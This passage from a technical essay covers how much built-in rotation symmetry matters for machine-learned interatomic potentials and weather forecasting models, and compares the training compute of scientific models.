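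Unconstrained potentials rank at or near the top for both molecules and materials, which rules out reading the controlled results to mean that they must fall far behind at large scale. It is still unclear whether the equivariant models' small lead on neutral organics would widen further with more compute. Settling this would require training eSEN and AllScAIP on the same data at several equal compute budgets, with long-range attention in both models or in neither.

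## When a small symmetry error matters in practice

Potentials are ranked mostly by their average error on fixed sets of structures. In use, a potential often makes thousands or millions of predictions in a row, each for atom positions that depend on the earlier predictions. An error too small to notice in one prediction can then accumulate or change the result of the calculation.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* gives an example of a misleading average error. The researchers fine-tuned a small MACE model in three ways on DFT calculations of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. The version in which every parameter could change had the lowest force error on held-out structures, at 55 meV/Å, compared with 60 and 151 for the others. But when they used it to simulate a crystal of pure sulfur at 300 K, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 K within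 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The other two versions completed all 10,000 steps. All three had exact rotation symmetry because of MACE's design, so built-in symmetry did not prevent the failure.

Average errors also leave out calculations that never finish. *MatCalc* (Liu, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested ten potentials on 17 material properties. Some searches for an atom's path through a crystal failed to converge, at rates that varied by model.

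### Molecular dynamics

A simulation usually advances by a femtosecond or less per step, so a nanosecond takes at least a million steps. Random force errors largely cancel over so many steps, but a consistent bias does not.

In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) looked for such a bias in PET. They trained it on 1,593 configurations of liquid water, randomly reorienting each one on every pass, and then simulated water in three forms.

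A single molecule in a vacuum was the hardest test, because the training data contained only liquid. Nothing outside the molecule can turn it, so its angular momentum should stay constant. PET's forces added a small spurious torque, which slowly changed the direction of the angular momentum. The molecule also preferred some orientations to others, by a fraction of the thermal energy k_BT. The simulation still remained stable for several nanoseconds.

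Langer and colleagues found that the symmetry error had no measurable effect in liquid water. They simulated 512 molecules for a nanosecond, once with plain PET and once with its predictions averaged over 36 rotations and reflections. The spacing of the molecules and the rates at which they diffused and turned were the same within statistical error. In ice, the energies of different arrangements of the hydrogen atoms differ by only about 0.3 meV per molecule, and the symmetry error changed these differences by about 0.02 meV.

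Rotation error matters for gas-phase reactions, where chemists need accurate angular momentum, but hardly at all for a liquid that resembles the training data.

### Forces that do not come from an energy

Simulations tolerate errors in energy conservation much less well. Direct-force models give up exact conservation to train and predict faster. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) estimates that this makes training about three times faster.

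When a model computes forces as the slope of an energy, an atom that travels round a closed loop gains no net energy, because it returns to the energy it started from. When a model predicts forces directly, the atom can gain or lose energy on each loop. Suppose an atom moves in a circle with a radius of 1 ångström, and the model's error always pushes it forwards with a force of 1 meV/Å, which is below the average error of the best potentials. The atom gains 2π Å × 1 meV/Å, or about 6.3 meV, on every lap. After four laps it has gained about 25 meV, close to the thermal energy k_BT at room temperature (26 meV).

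Data augmentation can't teach a network to conserve energy, because energy conservation is a condition on how forces change, not a symmetry of the input. If moving atom A along x changes the force on atom B along y by some amount, then moving B along y must change the force on A along x by the same amount. A 30-atom structure has 4,005 such equalities, too many to check during training. A direct-force model can approximately satisfy them only by learning from similar structures in its data.

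Bigi and colleagues trained conservative and direct-force versions of PET on liquid water. The direct-force version's force error was about 30% higher. It also heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a thousand-odd steps) in a simulation that should have kept the total energy constant. At that rate, water at room temperature would reach its boiling point in about 10 picoseconds. The general-purpose Orb model, which was not trained specifically on water, heated it ten times faster.

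A thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature, hides this heating but causes other problems. When Bigi and colleagues applied a strong thermostat to each atom separately, the temperature was right but the molecules diffused about five times more slowly. The simulation therefore needs more steps to explore the same range of structures, which cancels the computational speedup. A thermostat that adjusts all the atoms together barely disturbed the motion and kept the average temperature within 1 degree of the target. But with direct-force PET, the oxygen atoms were 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold. With Orb, the oxygen was 70 degrees too cold and the hydrogen 36 degrees too hot.

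Qu and colleagues chose which properties to build into AllScAIP according to how hard each is to learn. The conservative version computes forces from the energy, while both versions leave rotation symmetry to training. The conservative version's energy drift on seven large molecules was small, though about three times that of the equivariant model UMA. In simulations of 39 molecular liquids, it predicted densities closer to experiment than eSEN did, although its all-to-all attention probably explains much of the difference.

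However, the AllScAIP model that came first in the chemical tests was the direct-force version. The conservative version tied for second with a direct-force eSEN. A laboratory that wants to run simulations should therefore not choose a model by rank alone.

### Relaxing a crystal and computing its vibrations

To find a crystal's stable shape, a program moves the atoms and adjusts the repeating unit, or cell, until the forces and stresses are close to zero. Software then identifies the crystal's symmetry, and a tiny error can change which symmetry it finds.

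In titanium, a small symmetry error can change the crystal structure that a relaxation reaches. At high temperature, titanium's atoms form a body-centred cubic arrangement, which is unstable without thermal motion. For this arrangement, an equivariant model predicts exactly zero force on the atoms and the same stress in every direction. The relaxation can therefore change the cell's size but not its shape, and the crystal remains cubic even though a distorted shape has lower energy. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* describes the same calculation with PET. PET's stress differed slightly between directions, which was enough to push the crystal out of the unstable arrangement and into a close-packed one.

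The equivariant result is correct for studying the high-temperature phase, but PET's result is more useful for finding the most stable form. The PET group suggests that such symmetry breaking may even be beneficial. Titanium's stable hexagonal form distorted only slightly.

The group repeated the relaxation for 256,963 crystals and counted how many kept their original symmetry. The answer depended on how far atoms could be from their ideal positions before the software reported a lower symmetry:

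| Forces | Tolerance 0.01 Å | Tolerance 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the energy | 70% | 88% |
| Predicted directly | 16% | 81% |

Most of the direct-force model's losses at the strict tolerance were therefore distortions of less than a tenth of an ångström. Some of the remaining losses may be real instabilities like titanium's.

A wrongly detected symmetry also affects calculations of a crystal's vibrations, or phonons. Programs usually plot vibration frequencies along special directions that depend on the symmetry, so a slight distortion of the crystal can make the plot look very different. The overall distribution of frequencies hardly changes, because it covers all directions. Direct forces cause a more serious problem, because vibration frequencies depend on how forces change as atoms move. PET's direct forces gave noticeably different frequencies even after the usual software corrections,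 and the group considers conservative models safer for phonon calculations.

### Generating structures

A chemist who generates a molecule usually doesn't care which way it faces, so a diffusion model can do without exact rotation symmetry. The molecule's handedness does matter, as AlphaFold 3's chirality errors illustrate.

Joshi expects this difference to decide which models keep built-in symmetry. He argues that built-in symmetry helps a simulation's energy surface stay smooth. Diffusion models train mostly on noisy structures that have no physical meaning, and he expects equivariant features to matter less there. He thinks it matters more to train on each example at many noise levels. Ordinary transformers run so efficiently on GPUs that they can make many more passes through the data than equivariant networks for the same compute.

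The replies Joshi records challenge both halves of the argument. Tim Duignan of Orbital Materials, the company behind Orb, argued that a smooth energy surface doesn't require equivariant features. Joshi accepts that his intuition may have been wrong, and the later results for PET and AllScAIP support Duignan. Both models learn rotation symmetry and give good results in simulations and vibration calculations, provided their forces come from an energy.

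Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam objected to the claim about generation. In his laboratory's comparison of diffusion models with equal numbers of parameters, the equivariant ones improved more with scale than the unconstrained ones. Joshi answered that comparing models by FLOPs or running time would be more practical. The choice matters because equivariant networks can do far more arithmetic per parameter. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, GATr did about ten times as much as the plain transformer.

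Mark Neumann, also of Orbital Materials, added that the choice of dataset can affect the conclusions of scaling studies. Joshi now thinks that the best network for a diffusion model may depend on the problem. His division by type of task is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a symmetry error matters, but a weaker guide to which architecture will perform best.

### What the certification scores measure

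The certification study of October 2026 tested 64 trained potentials without using any DFT results. It relied on properties that every correct energy surface must have. For rotation, the researchers turned a cluster of 13 atoms to eight random orientations and measured the average change in energy, ΔE, and the average departure of the forces from correct rotation, ΔF. The score is

exp(−(ΔE / 1 meV + ΔF / 1 meV/Å)),

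so a perfect model scores 1. They repeated the test for ten elements and averaged the scores. The equivariant MACE, GRACE, NequIP and Allegro families scored above 0.98. PET, Orb and AllScAIP scored close to zero.

The exponential makes the test so strict that even a small error can score near zero. Suppose that turning the cluster changes its energy by 4 meV, or 0.3 meV per atom, and its forces by 4 meV/Å. The score is then exp(−8), or 0.0003, which rounds to zero, as would the score for an error a hundred times larger. The study also has a pass mark, which allows up to 5 meV and 5 meV/Å, so a model just inside that limit would pass with a score of 0.00005.

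The same property can look very different on another scale, as in Qu and colleagues' own rotation test. They rotated 1,000 molecules and compared the directions of AllScAIP's forces before and after. The average cosine similarity was 0.9999, where 1 means perfect agreement. UMA scored the same, and an untrained AllScAIP scored 0.68. A cosine of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of about 0.8 degrees. For a force of 1 eV/Å, that is an error of 14 meV/Å, which is small relative to the force but more than enough to bring the certification score to zero. The certification study also used clusters of pure elements, including metals such as lithium and magnesium, which are unlike most of the molecules AllScAIP trained on.

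Some models with equivariant designs also lost points. Versions of UMA scored from 0.65 to 0.91, and two versions of EquiformerV2 scored only 0.05 and 0.02. EquiformerV2 probably lost points because it uses the same inexact sampling on a sphere as eSCN. Rounding in single-precision arithmetic also lowers scores slightly.

Reflection errors were more common among the equivariant models. The test used a crystal in which mirror symmetry alone makes one component of the shear stress zero. MACE and GRACE passed to the limit of numerical precision. UMA and eSEN, which have built-in rotation symmetry but not reflection symmetry, scored between 0.04 and 0.18, as did some DPA-4 models. This scale is also strict, since a score of 0.15 corresponds to an error of about 0.2% of the total stress. But a false shear stress always pushes the same way, so in a long simulation that lets the cell change shape,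 it can slowly shift the cell's angles away from their correct values.

### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

Most of these errors have a repair that needs no retraining:

| Repair | Computation | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the structure to a random orientation at every simulation step | Almost no extra | Simulations at constant temperature |
| Average over a grid of 18 to 150 rotations and reflections | 18 to 150 times a single prediction | Relaxation and checks on other results |
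| Average a structure and its mirror image | Twice a single prediction | Reflection errors |
| Remove the parts of the forces that break the crystal's symmetry | Almost no extra | Relaxing a crystal of known symmetry |
| Combine direct forces with occasional exact ones | About 20% more than direct forces alone | Fast simulations |

Random orientations keep the error from always pushing in the same direction, but they add a little noise, so energy is no longer exactly conserved. Langer and colleagues found that a mild thermostat fully compensated for this in liquid water. Constant-energy simulations have no thermostat.

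Averaging over a larger grid gives a smaller symmetry error. Langer and colleagues reduced the computation by using averaged forces only at every tenth step, because the symmetry error changes slowly as the atoms move. By a simple count, a grid of 36 takes about 4.6 times the computation of plain PET this way, instead of 36 times. With direct-force PET, averaging also raised the share of crystals that kept their symmetry from 16% to 77% at the strict tolerance.

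Even so, averaging did not eliminate the error. The angular momentum of the single water molecule still changed direction, though much more slowly, and cubic titanium still collapsed, although later. Removing the parts of the forces that symmetry forbids kept titanium cubic, but this requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and it hides real instabilities just as an equivariant model does.

None of the repairs for rotation restores energy conservation. To do that, Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model to predict both direct forces and exact ones, which are computed from the slope of the energy. The direct forces move the atoms at every step, and every eighth step the program also computes the exact forces and corrects for the difference. If exact forces take twice as long as direct ones, the average step should take 12.5% longer than with direct forces alone. The measured slowdown was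 about 20%. For water, the results were practically indistinguishable from those with exact forces throughout, and the oxygen and hydrogen atoms both had the right temperature.

A simulation with exact forces can still drift if the energy surface has small jumps. According to the certification study, this happened with a conservative version of Orb that limits how many neighbours each atom can have, because the predicted energy jumps when one neighbour replaces another.

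Langer and colleagues also warn that, however much an unconstrained model is tested, its broken symmetry could still cause a grossly wrong prediction on some structure. An exactly equivariant model can't fail in that way, but it can fail in others, as the fine-tuned MACE does.

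## Weather forecasting

Designers of weather forecasting models have to decide whether to build in a rotation symmetry that holds only in part. The atmosphere lies on a sphere, but the Earth's spin, coasts and mountains give it a preferred orientation, unlike an isolated molecule, whose rotation symmetry is exact.

### A planet with a fixed orientation

Air that moves over a spinning planet drifts sideways, to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern. The Coriolis parameter sets the strength of this effect:

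f = 2Ω sin(latitude),

where Ω is the Earth's rotation rate, about 7.29 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second. The parameter is zero at the equator, 0.73 × 10⁻⁴ per second at 30 degrees and 1.26 × 10⁻⁴ at 60 degrees. A wind of 20 metres per second at 60 degrees north gets a sideways acceleration of 0.0025 m/s². If nothing opposed it, this would change the wind's velocity by about 9 metres per second in an hour.

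Around an area of low pressure at 60 degrees latitude, the sideways push from Earth's rotation roughly balances the inward push of the surrounding higher pressure, so the air circles the low instead of filling it. If a researcher augments the training data by rotating the globe so that the low sits on the equator, the sideways push there is zero, and real air would flow straight in and fill the low. But the rotated map for six hours later still shows air circling it, so training on this pair of maps would teach the network false physics.

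Extra inputs can restore the symmetry on paper, just as Brehmer and colleagues restored it for falling objects by including the direction of gravity. Let x be the weather and c everything that fixes the orientation: terrain, coastlines, latitude and the position of the sun. If R is a rotation of the globe, the true forecast F obeys

F(Rx, Rc) = R F(x, c),

so rotating the weather and the planet together rotates the forecast. A rotated copy of both would be a valid training example, but every such copy describes the same Earth. No record exists of the weather with the Himalayas on the equator, and no forecaster needs to predict it.

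Only part of the symmetry is useful on Earth. Air over the Pacific follows the same laws as air over the Atlantic at the same latitude, so a model that applies one rule everywhere can learn from both, but sunlight complicates this. *PEAR* (2025) describes a network trained on one state per day, always at midnight Universal Time, when the sun is over the Pacific. Training it on a similar number of states taken every two hours, so that the sun stood over different longitudes, appeared to help variables that follow the daily cycle, though the wind seemed to benefit less.

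A network trained on only one orientation can fail badly on another. *Online learning in idealized ocean gyres* (2024) used a simulated ocean with a mirror symmetry, meaning that flipping east and west gives another valid ocean if the signs of the spin, the wind forcing and the currents' rotation also change. Networks trained on the unflipped ocean performed poorly on the flipped one, and only four stayed stable through a 24-year run.

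### The shape of the sphere

A weather model can account for the Earth's spherical shape without having rotational symmetry built in. Most weather data come on a latitude-longitude grid with points every 0.25 degrees, which gives 721 rows and 1,440 columns. The columns are about 28 km apart at the equator but only 2.4 km apart at 85 degrees latitude. If a network groups the grid into patches of four by four points, its patches are therefore 111 km wide at the equator and 10 km wide at 85 degrees. A third of the rows lie poleward of 60 degrees, although that region covers only 13% of the Earth's surface.

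Designers can correct this distortion without making the network equivariant. One option is HEALPix, a grid from astronomy that divides the sphere into cells of equal area. In *Comparing and Contrasting DLWP Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics*, Karlbauer, Maddix and colleagues (2024) moved three ordinary networks from a latitude-longitude grid of 2,048 points to a HEALPix grid of 768. All three made better forecasts at longer lead times, even though the new grid had fewer points. The networks were still not rotation-equivariant, so the gain came from the grid's geometry.

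Even an equal-area grid such as HEALPix is not symmetric under every rotation. In *PEAR*, the equivariance error rose and fell eight times as the globe was turned through a full circle about its polar axis, a pattern the paper attributes to the arrangement of the HEALPix cells.

### Spherical filters, meshes and transformers

Spherical Fourier neural operators (SFNOs) are the weather models closest in design to equivariant potentials. An SFNO converts each map, such as a map of temperature, into a sum of spherical harmonics. It then multiplies all coefficients of the same order l by one learned number and converts the result back to a map. As in NequIP, scaling these coefficients together preserves how they rotate, so this step is equivariant.

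This guarantee has two limits. First, a filter that depends only on l treats all directions alike, so it cannot respond differently to air from the west and air from the north. Second, the guarantee covers scalar quantities such as temperature but not the wind, which weather data store as an eastward and a northward component. If the wind at a point blows east at 10 metres per second, rotating the globe 90 degrees about that point so that the wind blows north changes the components from (10, 0) to (0, 10). An SFNO treats the components as two separate maps, with no rule linking them.

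*Dandelion* (2026) shows the second limit in a test on simulated jet streams, each in six randomly tilted versions. The researchers forecast every version and rotated the results back to the original orientation. An exactly equivariant network would have produced six identical forecasts, but SFNO's differed.

*Low-Rank Clebsch–Gordan Coupling for Equivariant Spherical Forecasting* (2026) adds the tensor product that NequIP uses, along with two other changes. In an example with one weather state and one rotation, equivariance error was visible for SFNO but not for the new model at the same scale. The researchers also added the three changes one at a time. The first, which made the network keep the full range of spatial detail, cut the mean squared error of one-day forecasts by more than half, from 187.7 to 81.5. It also raised the anomaly correlation, which measures how well a forecast matches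 departures from normal weather, from 84.0% to 93.4%. However, it reduced the equivariance error by only about 30%, from 0.095 to 0.067.

In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) deliberately loosened the symmetry of the SFNO design by using four blocks of local filters for every block of global spherical filters. The local filters can be directional, which suits air flowing around mountains, but they are only approximately equivariant.

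Graph models represent the atmosphere on a mesh whose points are spread almost evenly over the sphere. Google DeepMind's GraphCast passes messages along such a mesh, but it also takes each point's latitude and longitude as inputs, so its design does not guarantee equivariance. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses attention between points of a similar grid.

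Transformers usually have the least built-in geometry, but Huawei's Pangu-Weather is an exception. Its attention scores are adjusted by learned position terms that differ for each latitude and height but are the same for every longitude. The design thus keeps the symmetry around the polar axis and deliberately drops the other rotational symmetries, which the Earth's spin breaks. Microsoft's Aurora is a much larger transformer of the same general type, with 1.3 billion parameters. *Otter Weather* (2026) places Stormer, another transformer, in a recent trend towards networks that have few built-in priors and need little compute. According to the paper, the specialised features of leading models often lead to training runs of hundreds of GPU-days.

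### Forecast skill and long-run stability

NVIDIA's two probabilistic models come from overlapping groups of researchers but take opposite approaches. A probabilistic model produces many possible forecasts, called an ensemble, so forecasters can judge how likely each outcome is. The usual point of comparison is GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind.

FourCastNet 3 uses spherical filters throughout. In forecasts for 2020, it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. It computes a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on one GPU, about eight times faster than GenCast. The first stage of training took about 80,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning took nearly 10,000 more. Its forecasts stayed stable for 60 days, and after 15 days the strength of its weather patterns at each spatial scale was still within about 20% of the real atmosphere's.

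ATLAS, the other model, is a standard transformer (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*). It predicts the change over six hours from weather maps shrunk to a one-degree grid, and a second transformer restores the fine detail. The only spherical feature the paper describes in the architecture is padding that gives points at the edge of the map their true neighbours. In 15-day forecasts with 56 ensemble members, ATLAS was significantly better than GenCast on most variables.

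These results suggest that a general transformer can at least equal a spherical design at lead times of up to two weeks. But the models differ in training objective, resolution and compute, and neither group trained the other's architecture in the same setting. The results also don't show which design is more stable over longer periods, because ATLAS was tested for 15 days and FourCastNet 3 for 60.

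Karlbauer and colleagues tested much longer runs. They trained 179 network configurations three times each, with 50,000 to 128 million parameters, on the same eight weather variables. ConvLSTM, an older network with no spherical features, gave the best forecasts up to 14 days ahead. A plain Swin transformer, the type of network behind Pangu-Weather, came second. It computes attention within small windows. Pangu-Weather did worse than the plain Swin at these lead times, though the small set of variables may have made its special features less useful.

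The ranking changed in year-long runs. Most of the plain networks produced impossible weather, while SFNO, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather stayed plausible. SFNO also reproduced the trade winds and the mid-latitude westerlies most accurately. ConvLSTM on a latitude-longitude grid predicted implausibly high pressure near the north pole within days, but the HEALPix version lasted about 40 days before its tropical pressures went wrong.

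This is the best evidence that spherical designs help, but it does not isolate the effect of rotation symmetry. The plain Swin transformer also remained stable for a year once it ran on the HEALPix grid, and so did the original FourCastNet, which has no spherical filters. The grid was also coarse, with points more than 600 km apart at the equator, so the ranking may not hold at the resolution of current models.

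### Scaling studies from 2026

In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five model designs on the same data at 0.25-degree resolution. They fitted the squared error of a six-hour forecast as a power of the amount of training data, which here too includes the length of training. The table gives the size of each published model, the fitted data exponent, the fall in error it implies for ten times as much training, and the speed on one GPU in trillions of operations per second.

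| Model | Design | Published size (million parameters) | Data exponent | Fall in error for tenfold data | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer | 1,300 | 0.51 | 3.2× | 368 |
| AIFS | Graph transformer | 255 | 0.46 | 2.9× | 34 |
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | 276 | 0.43 | 2.7× | 34 |
| GraphCast | Graph network | 37 | 0.36 | 2.3× | 10 |
| SFNO | Spherical filters | 433 | 0.34 | 2.2× | 10 |

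The speeds for Pangu-Weather and SFNO come from a test with artificial data, because data loading slowed both models in the real runs.

SFNO, the only one of the five with rotation symmetry built into its main operation, has the smallest exponent. This is the opposite of what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found for molecules. But SFNO has other handicaps that could explain its result. Its filters have no direction, and the experiment with a full range of spatial detail suggests that the standard version discards useful information. Yu and colleagues also had to train it at a tenth of its original learning rate to keep it stable.

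The ranking also depends on the measure. GraphCast had the lowest error for a given number of parameters and the best forecasts of temperature near the ground, while Aurora was best for wind. GraphCast was ahead after 30 terabytes of training data, and Aurora was ahead after 100. The networks also ranged in size from tens of millions of parameters for GraphCast to hundreds of millions for SFNO. Six-hour error is a poor measure of stability, which is the main strength of spherical designs.

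Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, studied a single design in more depth, a plain Swin transformer with few changes for weather. The network receives each point's position on the sphere, the cosine of latitude, the terrain and a land-sea map, and its attention windows wrap around the globe from east to west. They varied compute C from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With the best split between model size and training length, squared error fell as 1/C^0.217, so a hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by a factor of about 2.7.

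At the top of that range, a version with 204 million parameters matched GraphCast's accuracy for forecasts of up to ten days. The researchers estimate that training it took 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, compared with about 10²¹ for GraphCast. The difference in training time was larger. The transformer's main training run took about 6 hours on 32 GPUs, while GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips of a similar generation. Graph operations, like equivariant layers, spend much of their time moving data in memory.

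This is strong evidence that a spherical mesh is unnecessary for ten-day accuracy, but it compares a 2026 training recipe with a model from 2022. Nobody has retrained GraphCast with the newer recipe at the same budgets. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) notes that studies of single-step error leave out how errors compound when a model takes its own forecasts as input. However, Subramanian's group found that forecasts up to ten days ahead improved with compute, though the gains shrank at the largest budgets.

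### One Earth and forty years of data

Nearly all of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF. A reanalysis combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the complete state of the atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements. Subramanian and colleagues used a version containing about 350,000 hourly states from 1979 to 2022, each with 71 variables at about a million points.

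The training data are less varied than the number of hourly states suggests, because the weather at noon is much like the weather at one o'clock. Useful forecasts reach at most about two weeks ahead, so states further apart than that are roughly independent. The 38 years used for training therefore contain only about 1,000 independent stretches of weather, although each covers the whole globe and includes many separate storms. Each new year adds only 8,760 hourly states.

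To extend their scaling law, Subramanian's group trained a network with 385 million parameters for about 6 passes through the data and one with 1.24 billion parameters for about 14 passes. The larger network's training error came close to the value the law predicted, but its error on unseen weather levelled off well above that value. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced the gap between the two errors without improving the forecasts, so a shortage of distinct data is the most likely cause of the plateau.

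A symmetry prior should be most useful in such a case. But a standard transformer already applies the same weights at every location, so it pools examples from different regions except where it learns to use its position inputs to tell them apart. Exact equivariance would therefore add less here than it does for a molecule. The researchers did not train a spherical model at these budgets, so whether one would level off later is unknown.

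Simulation is the only way to get much more data. Physics-based models can produce thousands of years of weather. They could also simulate planets with other continents or a different axis of rotation, which would give a network more than one orientation to learn from. But a network trained on simulations would also learn the simulator's errors.

### Forecasts in operation

Forecasting centres now use models of this kind every day. ECMWF has run AIFS alongside its physics-based model since 2025. That year the US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's cyclone model in its official forecasts (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

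DeepMind published the model in *Nature* in August 2026 and made it open source. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it can give an extra day of warning, with three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared its track forecasts with those of the alternatives up to early September and found it the most accurate publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in both oceans.

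Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in early October as a Category 2 storm, is a recent example. Meszaros reports that conventional models at first forecast a track further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm could be luck, but the season's averages also favor DeepMind's model.

These results show that learned models can outperform physics-based ones at an important task. They are poor evidence about rotation symmetry, because the physics-based models have the laws of motion on a rotating sphere built in and still performed worse. The outcome depends on data, resolution and training objective as much as on architecture.

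### Isolating the effect of symmetry

No weather study has compared two networks that differ only in rotation symmetry at several compute budgets, as Brehmer and colleagues tried to do for colliding objects. SFNO would allow a fairly well-controlled test. One version would keep the current design, in which each block of 2l + 1 coefficients shares a single multiplier. The other would give every coefficient its own multiplier, which breaks the full symmetry but keeps the one around the polar axis. The grid, the training data and almost all the arithmetic would stay the same.

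In matched comparisons, grids suited to the sphere made forecasts better and long runs more stable, but plain transformers with position inputs have equalled or beaten spherical designs up to two weeks ahead. These results are evidence about geometry more than about symmetry. No one has yet measured the scaling exponents of a symmetric weather network and an otherwise identical one without the symmetry, so these results don't show whether the gap between them grows with compute.

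## Which sciences AI may speed up first

Forecasting centres began to rely on AI before anyone had measured what rotation symmetry is worth in a weather model. How much a science gains from AI therefore depends on more than the design of its networks. The three fields suggest four questions to ask about any other:

- Can a computer make new labels, or do they have to come from experiments or the historical record?
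- Is the symmetry exact, and do networks learn it easily?
- Does the use need the symmetry to hold exactly?
- How cheaply can someone check a prediction?

How fast a field can move depends mostly on how much labeled data it has and how much it costs to check results, while the two questions about symmetry mostly determine which network design suits the field.

| | Molecules and materials | Protein structure | Weather |
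|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new labels | DFT calculations, about 60 compute hours each for OMol25 | Experiments that can take months or years each | The historical record, which grows by 8,760 hourly states a year |
| Substitutes | Denoising pre-training | Predicted structures and unlabelled sequences | Simulated weather |
| Symmetry | Exact, and networks learn it to within a small error | Exact, and the last stage learns it cheaply | Partial, because of the Earth's spin, terrain and sunlight |
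| Does the use need it exactly? | Sometimes, as in gas-phase dynamics | No, but the handedness must be right | No |
| Checking a prediction | Another DFT calculation, then synthesis | A new experimental structure | Waiting a few days |

These fields differ in how much more data money can buy. A laboratory can double its molecular labels by paying for twice as much computing, but money can't buy a second historical record of the weather. Protein structures are in between, because more money pays for more experiments but each one is still slow.

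Proteins do have plenty of unlabelled data. Biohub (2026), a research institute in California, trained its protein language model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, roughly 15,000 for each experimental structure in SeedFold's training set. Ali Madani, who runs the protein-design company Profluent, told Fortune (2025) that developers are not close to exhausting the supply. But the sequences' variety matters as well as their number. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, researchers trained more than 300 models and found that some overfitted a standard database while others gave diminishing returns, so they added sequences from environmental samples.

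Sequences also can't fully replace structures. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wonders how well ESMFold2, the structure predictor built on ESMC, handles proteins very different from known ones. His team found that ESMFold2's predecessor did poorly on unusual proteins.

### How much compute scientific models use

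The controlled studies of symmetry used little compute compared with the largest scientific models, which in turn used little compared with language models. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported that biology models take between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations to train, and that the largest use about a hundredth as much compute as the largest language models. One of the biggest is xTrimoPGLM, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts its training at about 6 × 10²³ operations.

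Developers of weather and materials models more often publish training times, which must be multiplied by a computing speed to estimate operations. FourCastNet 3 took about 90,000 GPU-hours to train. Yu and colleagues measured a speed of 10 trillion operations a second for the related SFNO, and at that speed FourCastNet 3 would have used about 3 × 10²¹ operations. For eSEN, the fits by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh imply about 2.5 trillion operations a second, so the 300 GPU-days spent on a materials version come to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Both estimates could be several times too high or too low.

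| Training run | Operations | Multiple of the largest eSEN run in the scaling study |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eSEN run by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Largest runs on colliding objects | 10¹⁹ | 13 |
| eSEN for materials (estimate) | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 80 |
| GraphCast | 10²¹ | 1,300 |
| FourCastNet 3 (estimate) | 3 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 6 × 10²³ | 800,000 |
| Largest language models | about 10²⁶ | 130 million |

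Some large weather models need less compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, GenCast trained on 32 of Google's chips for five days, or about 3,800 chip-hours.

The materials version of eSEN used much more training compute than the scaling study, enough to test whether the study's trend continues. At 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fits predict that an unconstrained network would have 23 times eSEN's error. But PET, which is unconstrained, ranks slightly ahead of eSEN in the combined score for materials. The plain network in the scaling study was probably a poor stand-in for PET. The much larger xTrimoPGLM run provides no evidence about rotation symmetry, because that model takes only sequences as input.

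Epoch AI also fitted growth rates to the biology models that use the most compute. Training compute for protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a confidence range of 2.0 to 6.0. For specialised models such as AlphaFold, it has grown 2.2-fold a year since 2022, with a range of 1.1 to 7.4. Both rates are lower than the rapid growth before 2021 that Villalobos and Atanasov describe. Training compute for the largest AI models overall has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, so specialised biology models are falling behind by about a factor of two every year.

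Catching up in compute might not help biology models much. Epoch AI considers data a tighter limit than compute in biology, and a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs less than 10 million dollars, which a large company could easily afford.

### Drug binding strength

Drug binding strength illustrates what the four questions imply for a field with few labels and costly experiments. Chemists describe how tightly a molecule binds to a protein with its dissociation constant, the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the protein's binding sites. The binding energy is proportional to the logarithm of this constant, so at room temperature a tenfold change in the constant changes the energy by about 1.4 kilocalories per mole.

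Most labels come from making a compound and measuring its binding. Physics-based simulations can also estimate binding strength, but Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery spin-off of Google DeepMind, says such methods take a lot of computation and are difficult to carry out. The symmetry is exact and easy to respect, because binding strength is a single number that does not change when the protein and the molecule rotate together. Small violations of the symmetry are also tolerable. If a model's predicted energy varied by 0.1 kilocalories per mole with orientation, the predicted binding constant would change by about 18%, which matters little to a chemist looking for a tenfold improvement.

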